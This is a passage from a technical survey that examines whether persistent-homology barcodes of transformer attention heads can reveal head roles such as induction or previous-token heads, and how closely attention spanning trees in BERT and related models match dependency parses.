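Every test for a head role refers to particular tokens, such as the previous token, the first token, or the token that followed an earlier match. Recent work still tests for each role separately. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026), for example, classifies a language model's 192 heads with four scores: attention to the previous token, to the token after an earlier match, to the first token, and to anything within a window of five tokens. Each score is an average over chosen cells of the attention matrix. A barcode records the lengths of its bars but not which cells they come from, so one can work out which roles it could distinguish before looking at any real head.

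### Three roles with the same barcode

In a decoder head run on the eight-token text "lamp seven green fork lamp seven green fork", every token after the first might put 0.9 of its attention on a single earlier token and the other 0.1 on the remaining tokens it can see, including itself. Three heads that do this can have quite different roles.

A previous-token head links each token to the one before it, which gives a chain. A first-token head links every token to token 1, which gives a star. An induction head has nothing to match in the first copy of the block, so tokens 2, 3 and 4 attend to token 1 by default. In the second copy, each token attends to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. For example, the second "lamp" attends to the first "seven", and the last "fork" attends to the second "lamp". The resulting tree has the edges 2-1, 3-1, 4-1, 5-2, 6-3, 7-4 and 8-5.

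(The default is realistic. Bazarova and colleagues describe attention to the first token as known behaviour of copying heads that find no earlier match, and the replication that Olsson and colleagues published used the same rule to approximate an induction head.)

In each of the three heads, seven edges of length 0.1 connect the whole text, and all other edges are at least 0.9 long. All three barcodes therefore consist of seven H0 bars of length 0.1.

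| | Previous-token head | First-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the spanning tree | chain | star | three branches from token 1 |
| H0 bars | seven of length 0.1 | seven of length 0.1 | seven of length 0.1 |
| H0 mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Strong edges at tokens 1 to 8 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Longest path in the tree | 7 edges | 2 edges | 5 edges |
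| Induction score | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 | 0.9 |

Many other heads share this barcode. Token 2 can link strongly to only one earlier token, token 3 to either of two, and so on up to seven options for token 8, which makes 1 × 2 × … × 7 = 5,040 possible patterns. In each pattern, following the strong links backwards from any token leads to token 1, so these links form a spanning tree with seven edges of length 0.1.

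Heads with the same role can also have different barcodes. If a second previous-token head puts only 0.7 of its attention on the previous token, its bars have length 0.3, so its H0 mean is also 0.3. By this measure, the first-token head and the induction head are both closer to the original previous-token head than the second one is. In these examples, the H0 barcode shows how strongly a head concentrates its attention but not which tokens receive it.

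An induction head's barcode also depends on where the head attends by default, when there is nothing to copy. Suppose tokens 2, 3 and 4 attend to themselves instead of to token 1 when there is no match. The head still does induction exactly as before, and the four links in the second copy remain. But those links leave the text in four pieces, so the barcode now has four bars of length 0.1 and three of at least 0.9.

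### Shape, order and direction

The barcode loses three kinds of information here, including the shape of the tree. Eight points can form trees of 23 different shapes, and if all the edges have the same length, all 23 have the same H0 barcode.

Another is the order of the tokens. Renumbering the tokens by any permutation $\pi$ leaves the barcode unchanged, in every dimension:

$$d'_{ij} = d_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{barcode}(d') = \text{barcode}(d).$$

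Most head roles depend on token order. In an encoder such as BERT, numbering the tokens from the end of the text turns an ideal previous-token head into an ideal next-token head. A feature that ignores the numbering therefore can't distinguish the two, no matter how much of the attention graph's shape it captures.

Symmetrising also removes direction, but some of it can be inferred because each row of the attention matrix sums to one. A token can therefore have at most one outgoing edge with weight above 0.5. In the star, token 1 has seven edges of weight 0.9, so at least six of them must point towards it. Attention could run either way along the chain, so its direction can't be inferred.

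In a decoder, symmetrising with the maximum loses no information if the token order is known. Every link points to an earlier token, so the order gives each link's direction, and a token's weight on itself is one minus its weights on earlier tokens. The barcode doesn't record token order, so the directions can't be recovered from it.

Even the complete attention matrix for a single text may not be enough to identify a head's role. In the example, the induction head's tokens 4 to 8 all attend exactly three places back. A positional head that attends three places back, or to token 1 when there are fewer than three earlier tokens, would have the same matrix. Repeating a block of five tokens would distinguish the two heads, since the induction head would then attend four places back. With the 1,000-token block that Bajaj and colleagues use, a positional head could be confused with an induction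 head only if it always attended 999 places back.

Other roles can look the same when the text has no repetition. On eight different words, for example, the induction head finds no matches and produces the same star as the first-token head. Topological studies mostly use ordinary sentences, often short, so many of their attention graphs may contain little or no induction.

### What loops, degrees and directed graphs could restore

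Loops could recover some information about the edges outside the spanning tree, depending on whether the filtration fills triangles. If it leaves them empty, the H1 bars begin at the lengths of those edges. For eight tokens, the H0 and H1 bars together then amount to a list of all 28 edge lengths, divided into seven tree edges and 21 others.

Filling triangles captures more of the shape. In the first-token head, token 1 has strong edges to all the other tokens, so each later edge completes a triangle with token 1, and that triangle is filled immediately. The head therefore has no H1 bars, however it distributes its remaining attention.

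A head whose attention forms a chain can have H1 bars. Suppose that in a previous-token head on four tokens, token 4 attends to token 1 with weight 0.08 and to token 2 with weight 0, and token 3 attends to token 1 with weight 0.03. The loop 1-2-3-4 then closes at distance 0.92 and fills at 0.97, when the edge between tokens 1 and 3 enters. Of the two heads that Cherniavskii and colleagues draw for "There is snowing today.", the next-token head has one H1 bar, from a loop visible at an attention threshold of 0.05, and the separator head has none. But these loops depend on the weakest edges in the graph, so a small shift in the attention left over from a head's main target can create or remove a bar.

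The number of edges at each token, called its degree, distinguishes all three heads in the example, but studies of attention graphs typically use the *average* degree. A tree on eight tokens always has seven edges, so its average degree is 14/8 = 1.75 whatever its shape. The largest degree would be more useful, since it is 2, 7 and 3 for the three heads. Distances to pattern templates depend on order and direction, but they are not topological features.

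Directed homology takes the direction of edges into account, and *Persistent Path Homology of Directed Networks* (2017) compares two versions of it. The directed flag complex follows the same rule as the directed filtration of Perez and Reinauer, in which only triangles that form a directed cycle are left unfilled. Path homology works with sequences of directed edges. Both detect asymmetry, but path homology can distinguish some small patterns that the directed flag complex cannot.

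In one four-token attention pattern, tokens 3 and 4 each divide their attention between tokens 1 and 2, as they might in a head that attends to two markers. In a second pattern, token 4 attends to tokens 2 and 3, which both attend to token 1. Both patterns are rings of four edges without triangles, so the directed flag complex finds one loop in each. Path homology finds a loop only in the first, because it fills the ring in the second, where two routes lead from token 4 to token 1.

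Keeping edge directions does not restore the token numbering, so previous-token and next-token heads remain indistinguishable. Direction also makes no difference to H0, because an edge joins two components whichever way it points. In a decoder, three tokens cannot form a directed cycle, so the directed flag complex fills every triangle and gives the same bars as the undirected one.

In Perez and Reinauer's experiments, the directed filtration did not improve accuracy on CoLA. With all 144 heads of a BERT model fine-tuned for four epochs, accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary filtration. After 10 and 20 epochs, the directed version was also about half a point lower. Repeated runs varied by about 0.3 points, so the two are roughly equal. Perez and Reinauer suggest that the software for the directed version may have produced images with inconsistent ranges, which would have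 made them hard for the network to compare.

These accuracies are only indirect evidence about heads' roles. Much of the signal on CoLA seems to come from how concentrated attention is, and a classifier that relies on concentration does not need information about direction. Cherniavskii and colleagues suggest path homology for future work but report no results for it.

### Mapping heads by their barcodes

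Real heads might still sort by role if, say, separator heads concentrated their attention more than positional heads do. Perez and Reinauer looked for such a pattern in BERT fine-tuned on CoLA. For a given sentence, they computed each head's persistence diagram, in which every bar is a point. They then measured how far apart the 144 diagrams were, using the 1-Wasserstein distance:

$$W_1(D, D') = \min_{\pi} \sum_{x} |x - \pi(x)|.$$

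Here $\pi$ pairs the points of one diagram with those of the other. A point may also pair with the diagonal, where birth equals death, so the two diagrams can have different numbers of points. UMAP, an algorithm that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible, then turned these distances into a map with one dot per head.

Perez and Reinauer drew a separate map for each filtration and dimension, eight per sentence. For each sentence, they assigned every head by hand to one of Kovaleva and colleagues' classes (all but the block class) and coloured its dot to match.

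The colours were spread over the maps, and no class dominated any area. At most, vertical and heterogeneous heads tended to lie apart, mainly in the H1 maps of the ordinary filtration.

This result is unsurprising for H0. All heads have the same number of H0 bars for a given sentence, so the distance between two heads is roughly the sum of the differences between their bars, matched in order from longest to shortest. The previous-token, first-token and induction heads from the example would lie at the same point, while the previous-token heads with weights of 0.9 and 0.7 would be 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 apart. The H0 maps could have reproduced the classes only if each class had its own typical strength of attention.

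The maps contained clusters whose members stayed largely the same from one sentence to the next. Perez and Reinauer report cluster sizes and overlaps for three sentences. The table compares these overlaps with those expected if the heads in each cluster were chosen at random.

| Maps | Cluster sizes for the three sentences | Heads of the smallest cluster found in the other two | Expected by chance |
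|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, H0 | 23, 30, 59 | 20 and 23 | 5 and 9 |
| Triangles filled, H1 | 49, 86, 72 | 49 and 45 | 29 and 25 |
| Triangles filled, H2 (cavities) | 61, 38, 64 | 36 and 33 | 16 and 17 |
| Directed, H1 | 51, 82, 68 | 41 and 35 | 29 and 24 |
| Directed, H2 | 63, 91, 96 | 58 and 60 | 40 and 42 |

All the overlaps exceed chance, the H0 overlap by the most. Perez and Reinauer write that the other sentences' clusters contain on average more than 90% of the smallest cluster. That is true for the undirected maps, but the figures for directed H1 are only 80% and 69%. High percentages are also easier to reach with large clusters, since a cluster of 96 heads would contain, on average, two thirds of any random group.

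Perez and Reinauer conclude that heads specialise in searching for specific information. The stable clusters support the weaker claim that a head's barcode looks similar from sentence to sentence, which could happen without any specialised search. A head whose query and key matrices produce large scores will tend to concentrate its attention on most texts, and so have short bars. Perez and Reinauer could find no pattern shared by the diagrams in the H0 cluster. In the H1 cluster with filled triangles, nearly all the loops fill as soon as they close, as one would expect of star-shaped graphs. But the colours show that this cluster doesn't coincide with the vertical heads. CoLA's sentences are short, and other kinds of head may also produce few lasting loops in a short sentence.

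The lack of a visible match on these maps is also weak evidence that none exists. Perez and Reinauer report seeing similar patterns for many sentences but show only three. They don't report checking whether a second person would assign the same classes, and many matrices fall between classes. UMAP can distort distances, and its output depends on the number of neighbours chosen. They also compared the colours and clusters by eye.

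A stricter test would skip the map and predict each head's class from those of the five heads nearest to it in Wasserstein distance. Repeating this with shuffled labels would show how often chance does as well. The test would need only the distances and labels the study already had. One could also replace the four visual classes with scores for actual roles, since "vertical" covers heads that attend to the first token, the separator or both.

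### Sensitivity to grammar and grammatical function

Cherniavskii and colleagues are much more optimistic about roles. They write that their analysis "proves" topological methods can help with "identifying heads with linguistic functions". They offer several grounds:

- The classifier that uses all heads does well on some constructions, including simple sentences and those with auxiliary verbs, and only moderately on others, such as questions.
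- Different features matter for different constructions. For example, attention to the first token in the middle and higher layers helps with passives, and attention to commas in the lower layers helps with questions.
- In the BLiMP test, the best single head varies with the kind of error.
- Some heads' H0 sums shift between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. One example is layer 10, head 0 on CoLA's questions.
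- The results agree with earlier findings that one head can have several functions, that some phenomena need several heads, and that heads in nearby layers do similar things.

The evidence about constructions comes from a classifier that combines all the heads, so we cannot use it to assign a function to any one head. The features that help with passives and questions are also distances to attention patterns, not barcode features. Only the BLiMP and H0-sum results concern individual heads. They show that a head is sensitive to acceptability, meaning that a summary of its graph differs between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. To have a grammatical function, a head must also link the words that stand in the relevant relation.

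A head can be sensitive to agreement errors without checking agreement. With a full stop and BERT's two markers, "Many girls insulted themselves" has seven tokens and six H0 bars. Suppose a previous-token head gives 0.9 to each link in this sentence, for an H0 mean of 0.1. In "Many girls insulted herself", the unexpected word lowers one link to 0.7, and the mean rises to (5 × 0.1 + 0.3) / 6, or about 0.13. If this happened in every pair, the head would score 100% on this kind of error. But it never links "herself" to "girls", which checking agreement would require.

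The test can also miss a head that does find the pair of words that has to agree. A head that always links such a pronoun to the subject with a weight of 0.9, whether or not the two agree, may have the same H0 mean for both sentences.

Tests of sensitivity and tests of function seem to pick out different heads in BERT. Clark and colleagues found that determiners attend to their nouns most reliably in layer 8, head 11, and subjects to their verbs in layer 8, head 2. Cherniavskii and colleagues' best head for determiner-noun agreement errors is layer 7, head 0, and their best for subject-verb agreement errors is layer 8, head 0. Some papers number heads from zero and others from one, but that would shift a head number by only one, which is too little to explain the difference. The comparison assumes that both papers used the same release of BERT-base, because head numbers don't carry over between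 separately trained models.

The same objection applies to the evidence that heads have several functions. Layer 8, head 0 is the best head for argument structure, subject-verb agreement, and control and raising (how verbs such as "seem" and "try" share a subject with a second verb). It might perform all three functions, or its attention might become more diffuse whenever a sentence is odd. Pande and colleagues, whom Cherniavskii and colleagues cite in support, instead tested whether a head attends to the tokens that a role specifies. That test would help decide between the two explanations for layer 8, head 0, but Cherniavskii and colleagues do not report running it.

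### Barcodes and induction scores

Induction heads would allow a cleaner comparison, because their role has a numerical score. But no study appears to have compared the barcodes of individual heads with their induction scores.

Bazarova and colleagues come closest. They found that many of the heads their hallucination detector selected in at least 20% of runs are among the top 25 copiers. A randomly chosen head would be in the top 25 only 2.4% of the time, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. However, they report copying ranks only for the selected heads, so we can't tell how many strong copiers the detector passes over, or how the detector's scores relate to copying scores across all heads.

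The detector also uses more information than an ordinary barcode contains, because it distinguishes prompt tokens from response tokens. Renumbering tokens within the prompt or within the response leaves its score unchanged, but swapping tokens between the two can change it. The score so depends slightly on token order, but not enough to identify a head's role. If the first four tokens of the example are the prompt and the last four are the response, the previous-token, first-token and induction heads all score 0.1. The link with copying must therefore come partly from the detector's use of hallucination labels to select heads.

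*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) compares induction scores with another measure, a number $\rho$ computed from a head's weights without running the model on any text. A low $\rho$ indicates that the head depends little on the model's encoding of token positions. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between $\rho$ and the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were all within the lowest 7% to 30% of $\rho$ values, depending on the model. In a model with 1,024 heads, the lowest 30% is about 307 heads, so a low $\rho$ only narrows the search for induction heads. The paper calls a low $\rho$ necessary but not sufficient.

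*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their attention departs from what token types and their co-occurrence would predict. Three induction heads are in the top twenty, while the previous-token heads that supply them with information are near the bottom. Unlike the H0 barcode in the example, this ranking separates the two roles.

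A similar test of barcodes would need little computation. One would run a model on repeated random blocks, compute each head's barcode and induction score from the same attention matrices, and check whether the barcodes predict the scores better than a simple measure of attention concentration does.

Comparing each head's barcodes on repeated and unrepeated text might work better. Suppose an induction head gives a match an attention weight of 0.9, but gives token 1 only 0.6 when there is no match. On eight different tokens, all seven bars have length 0.4. On the repeated block, three bars have length 0.4 and four have length 0.1, so the H0 mean falls from 0.4 to 0.23. An ideal previous-token head has the same mean on both texts. But a head that attends to the earlier copy of the same token, with the same two weights, would show the same fall as the induction head. The H0 mean could therefore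 pick out heads that respond to repetition, but we would still need to check which tokens they attend to in order to identify the induction heads.

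## The spanning tree of attention compared with the dependency parse

An H0 barcode doesn't record which tokens the spanning tree joins, but anyone with the attention matrix can compute the tree. A dependency parse is also a tree, made of the grammatical links between words in a sentence. If a head's spanning tree matched the parse, the lengths of its H0 bars would be the attention-based distances between grammatically linked words, and a classifier that uses them would seem to rely on syntax. Several studies have compared spanning trees with dependency parses, though not to explain barcodes.

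### Dependency trees and how to score them

In a dependency tree, every word except the root has a parent, the word it depends on grammatically. (Linguists call the parent a "head", a term unrelated to attention heads.) In "The girl fed the small dog", the root is the verb "fed". "Girl" and "dog" depend on "fed" as its subject and object, the first "the" depends on "girl", and the second "the" and "small" depend on "dog". The six words therefore have five links.

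The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of these links that an extracted tree contains. It ignores the direction of each link and the type of relation. If $E_s$ is the set of links in the parse of sentence $s$ and $\hat E_s$ the set in the extracted tree, then

$$\text{UUAS} = \frac{\sum_s |E_s \cap \hat E_s|}{\sum_s |E_s|}.$$

*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) uses this version, which counts every link once. Averaging per-sentence scores would give more weight to links in short sentences.

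Two trees that ignore grammar can be scored by hand on the example:

| Extracted tree | Correct links | Wrong links | UUAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each word joined to the next | The–girl, girl–fed, small–dog | fed–the, the–small | 3/5 = 60% |
| Star: every word joined to "fed" | girl–fed, fed–dog | fed–The, fed–the, fed–small | 2/5 = 40% |

A random tree scores lower than the chain of adjacent words. It has $n-1$ links out of $n(n-1)/2$ possible word pairs, so it contains any given pair with probability $2/n$. Its expected score is therefore 33% for six words and 10% for twenty. The chain does well because related words are often adjacent, which makes it the baseline that matters. A head that always attends to the next word would match its score.

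A stricter measure, the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), counts a link only if the tree also has the right word as the parent.

### Extracting a tree from a head

Dependency parses link whole words, but BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so the first step is to merge the pieces. *What Does BERT Look At?* sums the attention to a word's pieces and averages the attention from them. If a word's attention to the three pieces of "waxwing" is 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, its attention to the whole word is 0.6. Averaging the attention from the pieces keeps the total from "waxwing" at one. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) sums the weights in both directions, so the total attention from a three-piece word is three times that from an undivided word.

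The second step deletes the rows and columns of the classification token and the separator, which are not part of a dependency parse. The third step finds the maximum spanning tree of the remaining matrix.

For undirected links, Kruskal's algorithm is enough. In a directed tree, each word except the root must have exactly one incoming edge, and the usual method is the Chu–Liu–Edmonds algorithm. It first picks the strongest incoming edge for every word except the root. If some of these edges form a cycle, as when the strongest edge into each of two words comes from the other, it merges the cycle into a single point, adjusts the weights of the edges that enter it, and repeats. The algorithm needs a root to start from, and Htut and colleagues supply the correct one from the parse.

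The direction of the edges can greatly affect the result. Htut and colleagues draw each edge from the attending word to the attended word, so their trees can follow attention from parents to dependents, but not easily from dependents to parents. Suppose that in the example every dependent gives 0.9 of its attention to its parent. "The" and "small" both attend to "dog", but the tree can keep only one of these edges. Both articles and "small" receive almost no attention, so the tree has to reach them through weak edges that may be wrong. It might recover only two of the five links, even though all five are clear in the head's attention.

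*Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)* (Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by multiplying the two weights of each pair, so that the score is $w_{ij}w_{ji}$ in both directions. Barcode studies usually take the larger weight instead, which can produce a different tree. For example, among three words A, B and C, suppose A gives 0.8 of its attention to B and 0.1 to C, B gives 0.1 to A and 0.3 to C, and C gives 0.5 to A and 0.4 to B. With the larger weight, the pairs AB, AC and BC score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, so the tree is AB and AC. With the product, they score 0.08, 0.05 and 0.12, so the tree is BC and AB.

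### Single relations and whole trees in BERT

Htut and colleagues studied the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have 24 layers of 16 heads, on English sentences from the Parallel Universal Dependencies (PUD) treebank, a collection of 1,000 parsed sentences from news and Wikipedia. They asked whether some heads track particular relations and whether any single head contains the whole parse.

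For single relations, they took the strongest link from each word instead of building a tree. For each relation, they counted how many of the correct links the best of the 384 heads recovered this way. The baseline always picks the word at the most common distance for that relation.

| Relation | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Most common distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object and verb | 86.4% | 69.3% | 40.5% |
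| Subject and verb | 60.7% | 50.2% | 40.4% |
| Preposition and noun | 88.8% | 75.6% | 38.7% |
| Determiner and noun | 96.3% | 74.4% | 56.7% |
| Adjective and noun | 84.0% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 62.6% | 58.5% | 57.6% |

The leads for objects, prepositions and determiners are far too large to come from choosing the best of many heads. For adjectives and adverbs, position explains nearly all of the score. BERT with random weights scored between 11% and 22%, so training produces these links.

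The results for whole trees are much weaker. Most of the trained models beat a right-branching tree, the chain in which each word links to its neighbour, but Htut and colleagues say the gap is not substantial. The extracted trees also started from the correct root, an advantage the chain lacked. The researchers conclude that BERT has specialist heads for some relations but no "generalist" head that parses a sentence much better than a trivial baseline. *What Does BERT Look At?* also declines to say that individual heads capture dependency structure as a whole.

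Kushnareva and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite point. They write that its spanning trees achieve a "prominent" UUAS, and take this to mean that attention graphs capture dependency relations. "Prominent" is the wrong word for the score of a complete tree from one head, which is what an H0 barcode summarises. The study's high scores are for single relations. Some of these relations also score well in the spanning trees, where subjects and objects still beat their baselines by a wide margin, but adjectives and adverbs do not. Even these results use the best head for each relation, chosen separately.

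The whole-tree result may understate how much of the parse attention heads contain, because the extraction method favours heads in which parents attend to dependents. A head in which dependents attend to parents could contain most of the parse and still score badly.

### Translation models and other languages

Researchers extracted spanning trees from individual heads before the work on BERT. In *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) trained models to translate English into seven languages and extracted trees from all 48 encoder heads of each model. The models took whole words as input, so there were no word pieces to merge. On the English PUD sentences, with the correct root supplied, directed UAS was 10.1% for random weights, 35.1% for the right-branching chain, and 88.2% for a supervised parser.

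The best head overall, in the English–Chinese model, reached 38.9%. In the Czech, German, Finnish and Russian models, the best head beat the chain by at most one point, and in the Estonian and Turkish models no head beat it. One head in the Czech model scored 35.08%, the same as the chain. Raganato and Tiedemann found that the higher-scoring trees mostly linked each word to the next, so the trees in these models that most resemble the parse do so largely because they are chains.

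English has a fairly fixed word order, which raises the question of whether the results hold elsewhere. Ravishankar and colleagues used a multilingual BERT with 144 heads and translations of the same sentences in 18 languages. They report the best head's UUAS before and after training the model further as a parser. A selection of their scores:

| Language | Chain of neighbours | Best head, original model | Best head after parser training |
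|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36% | 47% | 71% |
| German | 36% | 49% | 76% |
| Czech | 40% | 53% | 78% |
| Korean | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Hindi | 46% | 48% | 72% |
| French | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| Chinese | 41% | 42% | 38% |

The best head scores higher than the chain in every language, by about six points on average. In English the lead is 11 points, and it must come from links between non-neighbouring words, because the chain already contains every link between neighbours. About 64% of the correct links join non-neighbouring words, so the head finds at least a sixth of those links. Layer 10, head 8 is the best head for seven languages, including English, German, Czech and Russian, which is unlikely to be chance.

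In eight of the 18 languages, however, the lead is three points or less. Ravishankar and colleagues select the best head on the same sentences they use to score it, so a lead of one point, as in French, Italian and Chinese, means little. They suspect that splitting Chinese text into characters harms the comparison, since heads may be used to join characters into words. They found no explanation for French and Italian.

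Attention again recovers single relations better than whole trees. Layer 3, head 9 finds 60% of the links between subjects and verbs in English and 52% in Hindi. This head cannot be following word order alone, because always picking the most common distance would find 39% in English and only 10% in Hindi. The Hindi figure is so low because objects and their modifiers often come between a subject and its verb.

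### Attention after training on parses

The last column of the table shows that attention can contain most of a parse. Ravishankar and colleagues attached a parser to multilingual BERT and trained both on the 18 treebanks together. The English score rose from 47% to 71%, and the lowest layer to improve was layer 7. But the scores come from the treebanks used for training, so they don't show how well the trees would match parses of new sentences.

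In further runs, the researchers trained only some of BERT's parameters. Updating the query matrices alone gave 66% in English, and updating the key matrices alone gave 53%. Updating the value matrices alone gave 64%, even though a head's own value matrix doesn't affect its attention weights. The value matrix does change the vectors passed to later layers, and the best head after value-only training was in the last layer.

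*75 Languages, 1 Model* (2019) describes a similar change after training BERT on dependency treebanks. In one example sentence, a head that had mostly attended to punctuation shifted to words within the same phrase, and 13 other heads behaved similarly. The paper compares the heads' attention visually and does not score their trees.

Training on acceptability labels has no such effect. When Htut and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on CoLA, which many barcode studies also use, the best head's score for objects went from 86.4% to 84.2%, the best score for subjects went from 60.7% to 59.7%, and the UUAS of whole trees also changed little. Training on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, seemed to help with long-distance relations. For clauses that serve as subjects, the score rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. But all the published scores for this relation are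 multiples of 1/27, so the treebank probably contains only about 27 such clauses, and the rise would amount to four more correct predictions.

### From H0 bars to syntax

With these results in hand, one can check an inference that the barcode literature invites:

1. The finite H0 bars are the edges of the attention graph's spanning tree.
2. The spanning tree resembles the dependency parse.
3. Therefore H0 features measure syntax.

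The first statement is a theorem. The second holds only weakly, and for a different tree from the one that determines the bars. The third would not follow even if the second held perfectly.

*Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) states an assumption that would make the second statement true: every pair of words linked in the parse gets more attention than every unlinked pair. In the example sentence, the weakest of the five grammatical links would have to get more attention than any of the other ten pairs. The paper considers this assumption incorrect because a high attention weight can also reflect two mentions of the same person or two words with similar meanings.

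The condition is stricter than necessary, because the spanning tree equals the parse as long as each ungrammatical pair is weaker than every grammatical link on the path between its two words. For example, the link between "The" and "small" only has to be weaker than the links from each of them to "dog". Even so, the best English score is 47%, which means the trees miss more than half of the grammatical links.

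The tree behind a barcode also contains the special tokens that parsing studies remove. Suppose a head reads "Dogs chase small cats" followed by a separator, and each word gives 0.9 of its attention to the separator. "Dogs", "small" and "cats" each give 0.06 to their grammatical parents, and the remaining attention is spread thinly. When the separator is removed, the three grammatical links are the strongest, and the UUAS is 100%. With the separator included, the spanning tree is a star around it, with four bars of length 0.1. The grammatical links have length 0.94 and never enter the tree, so the perfect parsing score gives no information about the barcode. This example is extreme, but separators receive more than half of all attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10.

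Word pieces cause a smaller mismatch. Parsing studies merge them, while barcode studies usually keep each piece as a separate vertex. If "waxwing" has three pieces, two of the H0 bars may measure only how strongly those pieces attend to one another.

Suppose a head's spanning tree always equals the parse, with no special tokens or split words, and each dependent gives its parent a weight of 0.7. In "Dogs chase small cats", the links Dogs–chase, chase–cats and cats–small form a chain. In "She often sings loudly", the other three words all depend on "sings", so the links form a star. Both sentences have three bars of length 0.3, and therefore an H0 mean of 0.3, so the barcode can't distinguish them. The H0 mean here measures the strength of the links, which might vary with how common the words are or with the head's confidence in each parent.

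A barcode can still correlate with syntax even if the spanning tree does not resemble the parse. Kushnareva and colleagues found, using probes, that barcode features of some heads help predict the depth of a sentence's parse. This may simply be because those heads spread attention differently over sentences with deeper parses.

Fine-tuning offers an indirect test of whether H0 features predict acceptability because they measure how well a head's tree matches the parse. If they do, fine-tuning that makes them better predictors should also improve the match. Cherniavskii and colleagues trained a classifier on only the H0 means of BERT's heads. Fine-tuning BERT on CoLA raised the classifier's Matthews correlation from 0.338 to 0.635 on sentences from familiar publications, and from 0.372 to 0.542 on sentences from unfamiliar ones. In Htut and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on CoLA left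 the match with the parse almost unchanged. The two studies used different sizes of BERT, so a better test would measure both the classifier's performance and the match in one model. As far as the results can be compared, most of the added H0 signal seems to come from something other than a closer match to the parse.

### The "skeleton" of natural text

In layer 9, head 7 of BERT, human-written web texts tend to have lower H0 sums than texts generated by GPT-2. Kushnareva and colleagues conclude that attention in natural texts concentrates on the edges of the spanning tree, so the model focuses on sentence structure, or the tree's "skeleton". They say attention in machine-written texts spreads more evenly over all edges. The H0 sum alone classified these texts with 82% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for all their features together.

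The first part follows from the definition of the H0 sum, at least for texts of equal length. The statement about even spreading does not follow, because a higher sum can also mean that tokens attend more to themselves.

The step to sentence structure has less support. Every attention graph has a maximum spanning tree, whether or not the tree reflects grammar, and the paper doesn't compare the trees with parses. Kushnareva and colleagues also cut the texts off at 128 tokens, which would often include several sentences, and the spanning tree must join all of them. A dependency parse has no links between sentences or to BERT's two markers.

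The explanation could instead be vocabulary. In the web dataset, the machine-written texts contain 532,000 different words, while the human ones contain 220,000. GPT-2 wrote them by pure sampling, which draws each word from the model's full probability distribution and so produces many unlikely words. If BERT's attention is less concentrated around unexpected words, H0 sums would rise even if attention followed grammar just as well.

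The other two datasets are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In the Amazon reviews, the human and machine vocabularies are similar in size (47,000 and 49,000 words), and all the topological features together reach only 61.1% accuracy. In the news articles, the human vocabulary is larger (98,000 words, compared with 75,000), and accuracy is only 63.6%. The datasets also differ in text length, subject and generating model, any of which might matter. But a larger GPT-2 generated the reviews, so the 61.1% result is hard to reconcile with a structural difference that all GPT-style text shares. Kushnareva and colleagues base their claim of generality on web texts generated by larger versions of GPT-2, again by pure sampling.

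One could test the skeleton claim by splitting the weight $M$ on the spanning tree into parts:

$$M = M_{\text{parse}} + M_{\text{neighbours}} + M_{\text{markers}} + M_{\text{other}}.$$

$M_{\text{parse}}$ is the weight on links that also occur in the parse, $M_{\text{neighbours}}$ is the weight on other links between adjacent words, and $M_{\text{markers}}$ is the weight on links to special tokens. The claim would be well supported if human texts had a larger $M$ mainly because of $M_{\text{parse}}$, even when the texts were matched for word frequency. No study appears to have published this breakdown of $M$.

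### Syntax in the attention of newer models

The finding that single heads track single relations has held up in models other than BERT. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) reviews work on heads that track subjects, objects, prepositional complements and several kinds of modifier. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) also links such heads to grammatical ability. It followed BERT during training and found that heads which focus on a word's syntactic neighbours appear before scores on BLiMP's acceptability pairs improve.

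Extracting trees from decoders requires some changes, because the product that Ravishankar and colleagues use would be zero for every pair. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) instead picks the head that recovers each relation most often and computes an overall attachment score from these heads. A decoder could score well if one head found subjects and another found objects, even if neither head's spanning tree resembled a parse. These scores are therefore not comparable with Htut and colleagues' whole-tree results, and they give no information about the edges behind a particular head's H0 bars.

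Testing whether heads influence a model's syntactic predictions requires intervening on them. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) does this for heads that specialise in syntactic relations, such as attending from verbs to their subjects. The interventions affected syntactic predictions significantly more than interventions on random heads, but on only one of the paper's two measures. According to the paper, a head that specialises in a syntactic relation does not necessarily perform a specialised syntactic computation, since the model can get the same information in other ways.

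*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) measures how attention heads influence a model's output instead of analyzing their attention patterns. As a multilingual model translates, the method replaces the activity of one head at a time with activity from another prompt and measures which syntax the model is then more likely to produce. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single head in the relevant layer had a strong effect on syntax, while in mGPT the effect was more distributed. A head could have this influence even if its attention doesn't resemble a parse.

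No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have extracted whole spanning trees from the heads of a large decoder and compared them with both parses and barcodes. We therefore don't know how closely those trees follow grammar in current models.

### Heads that track nesting

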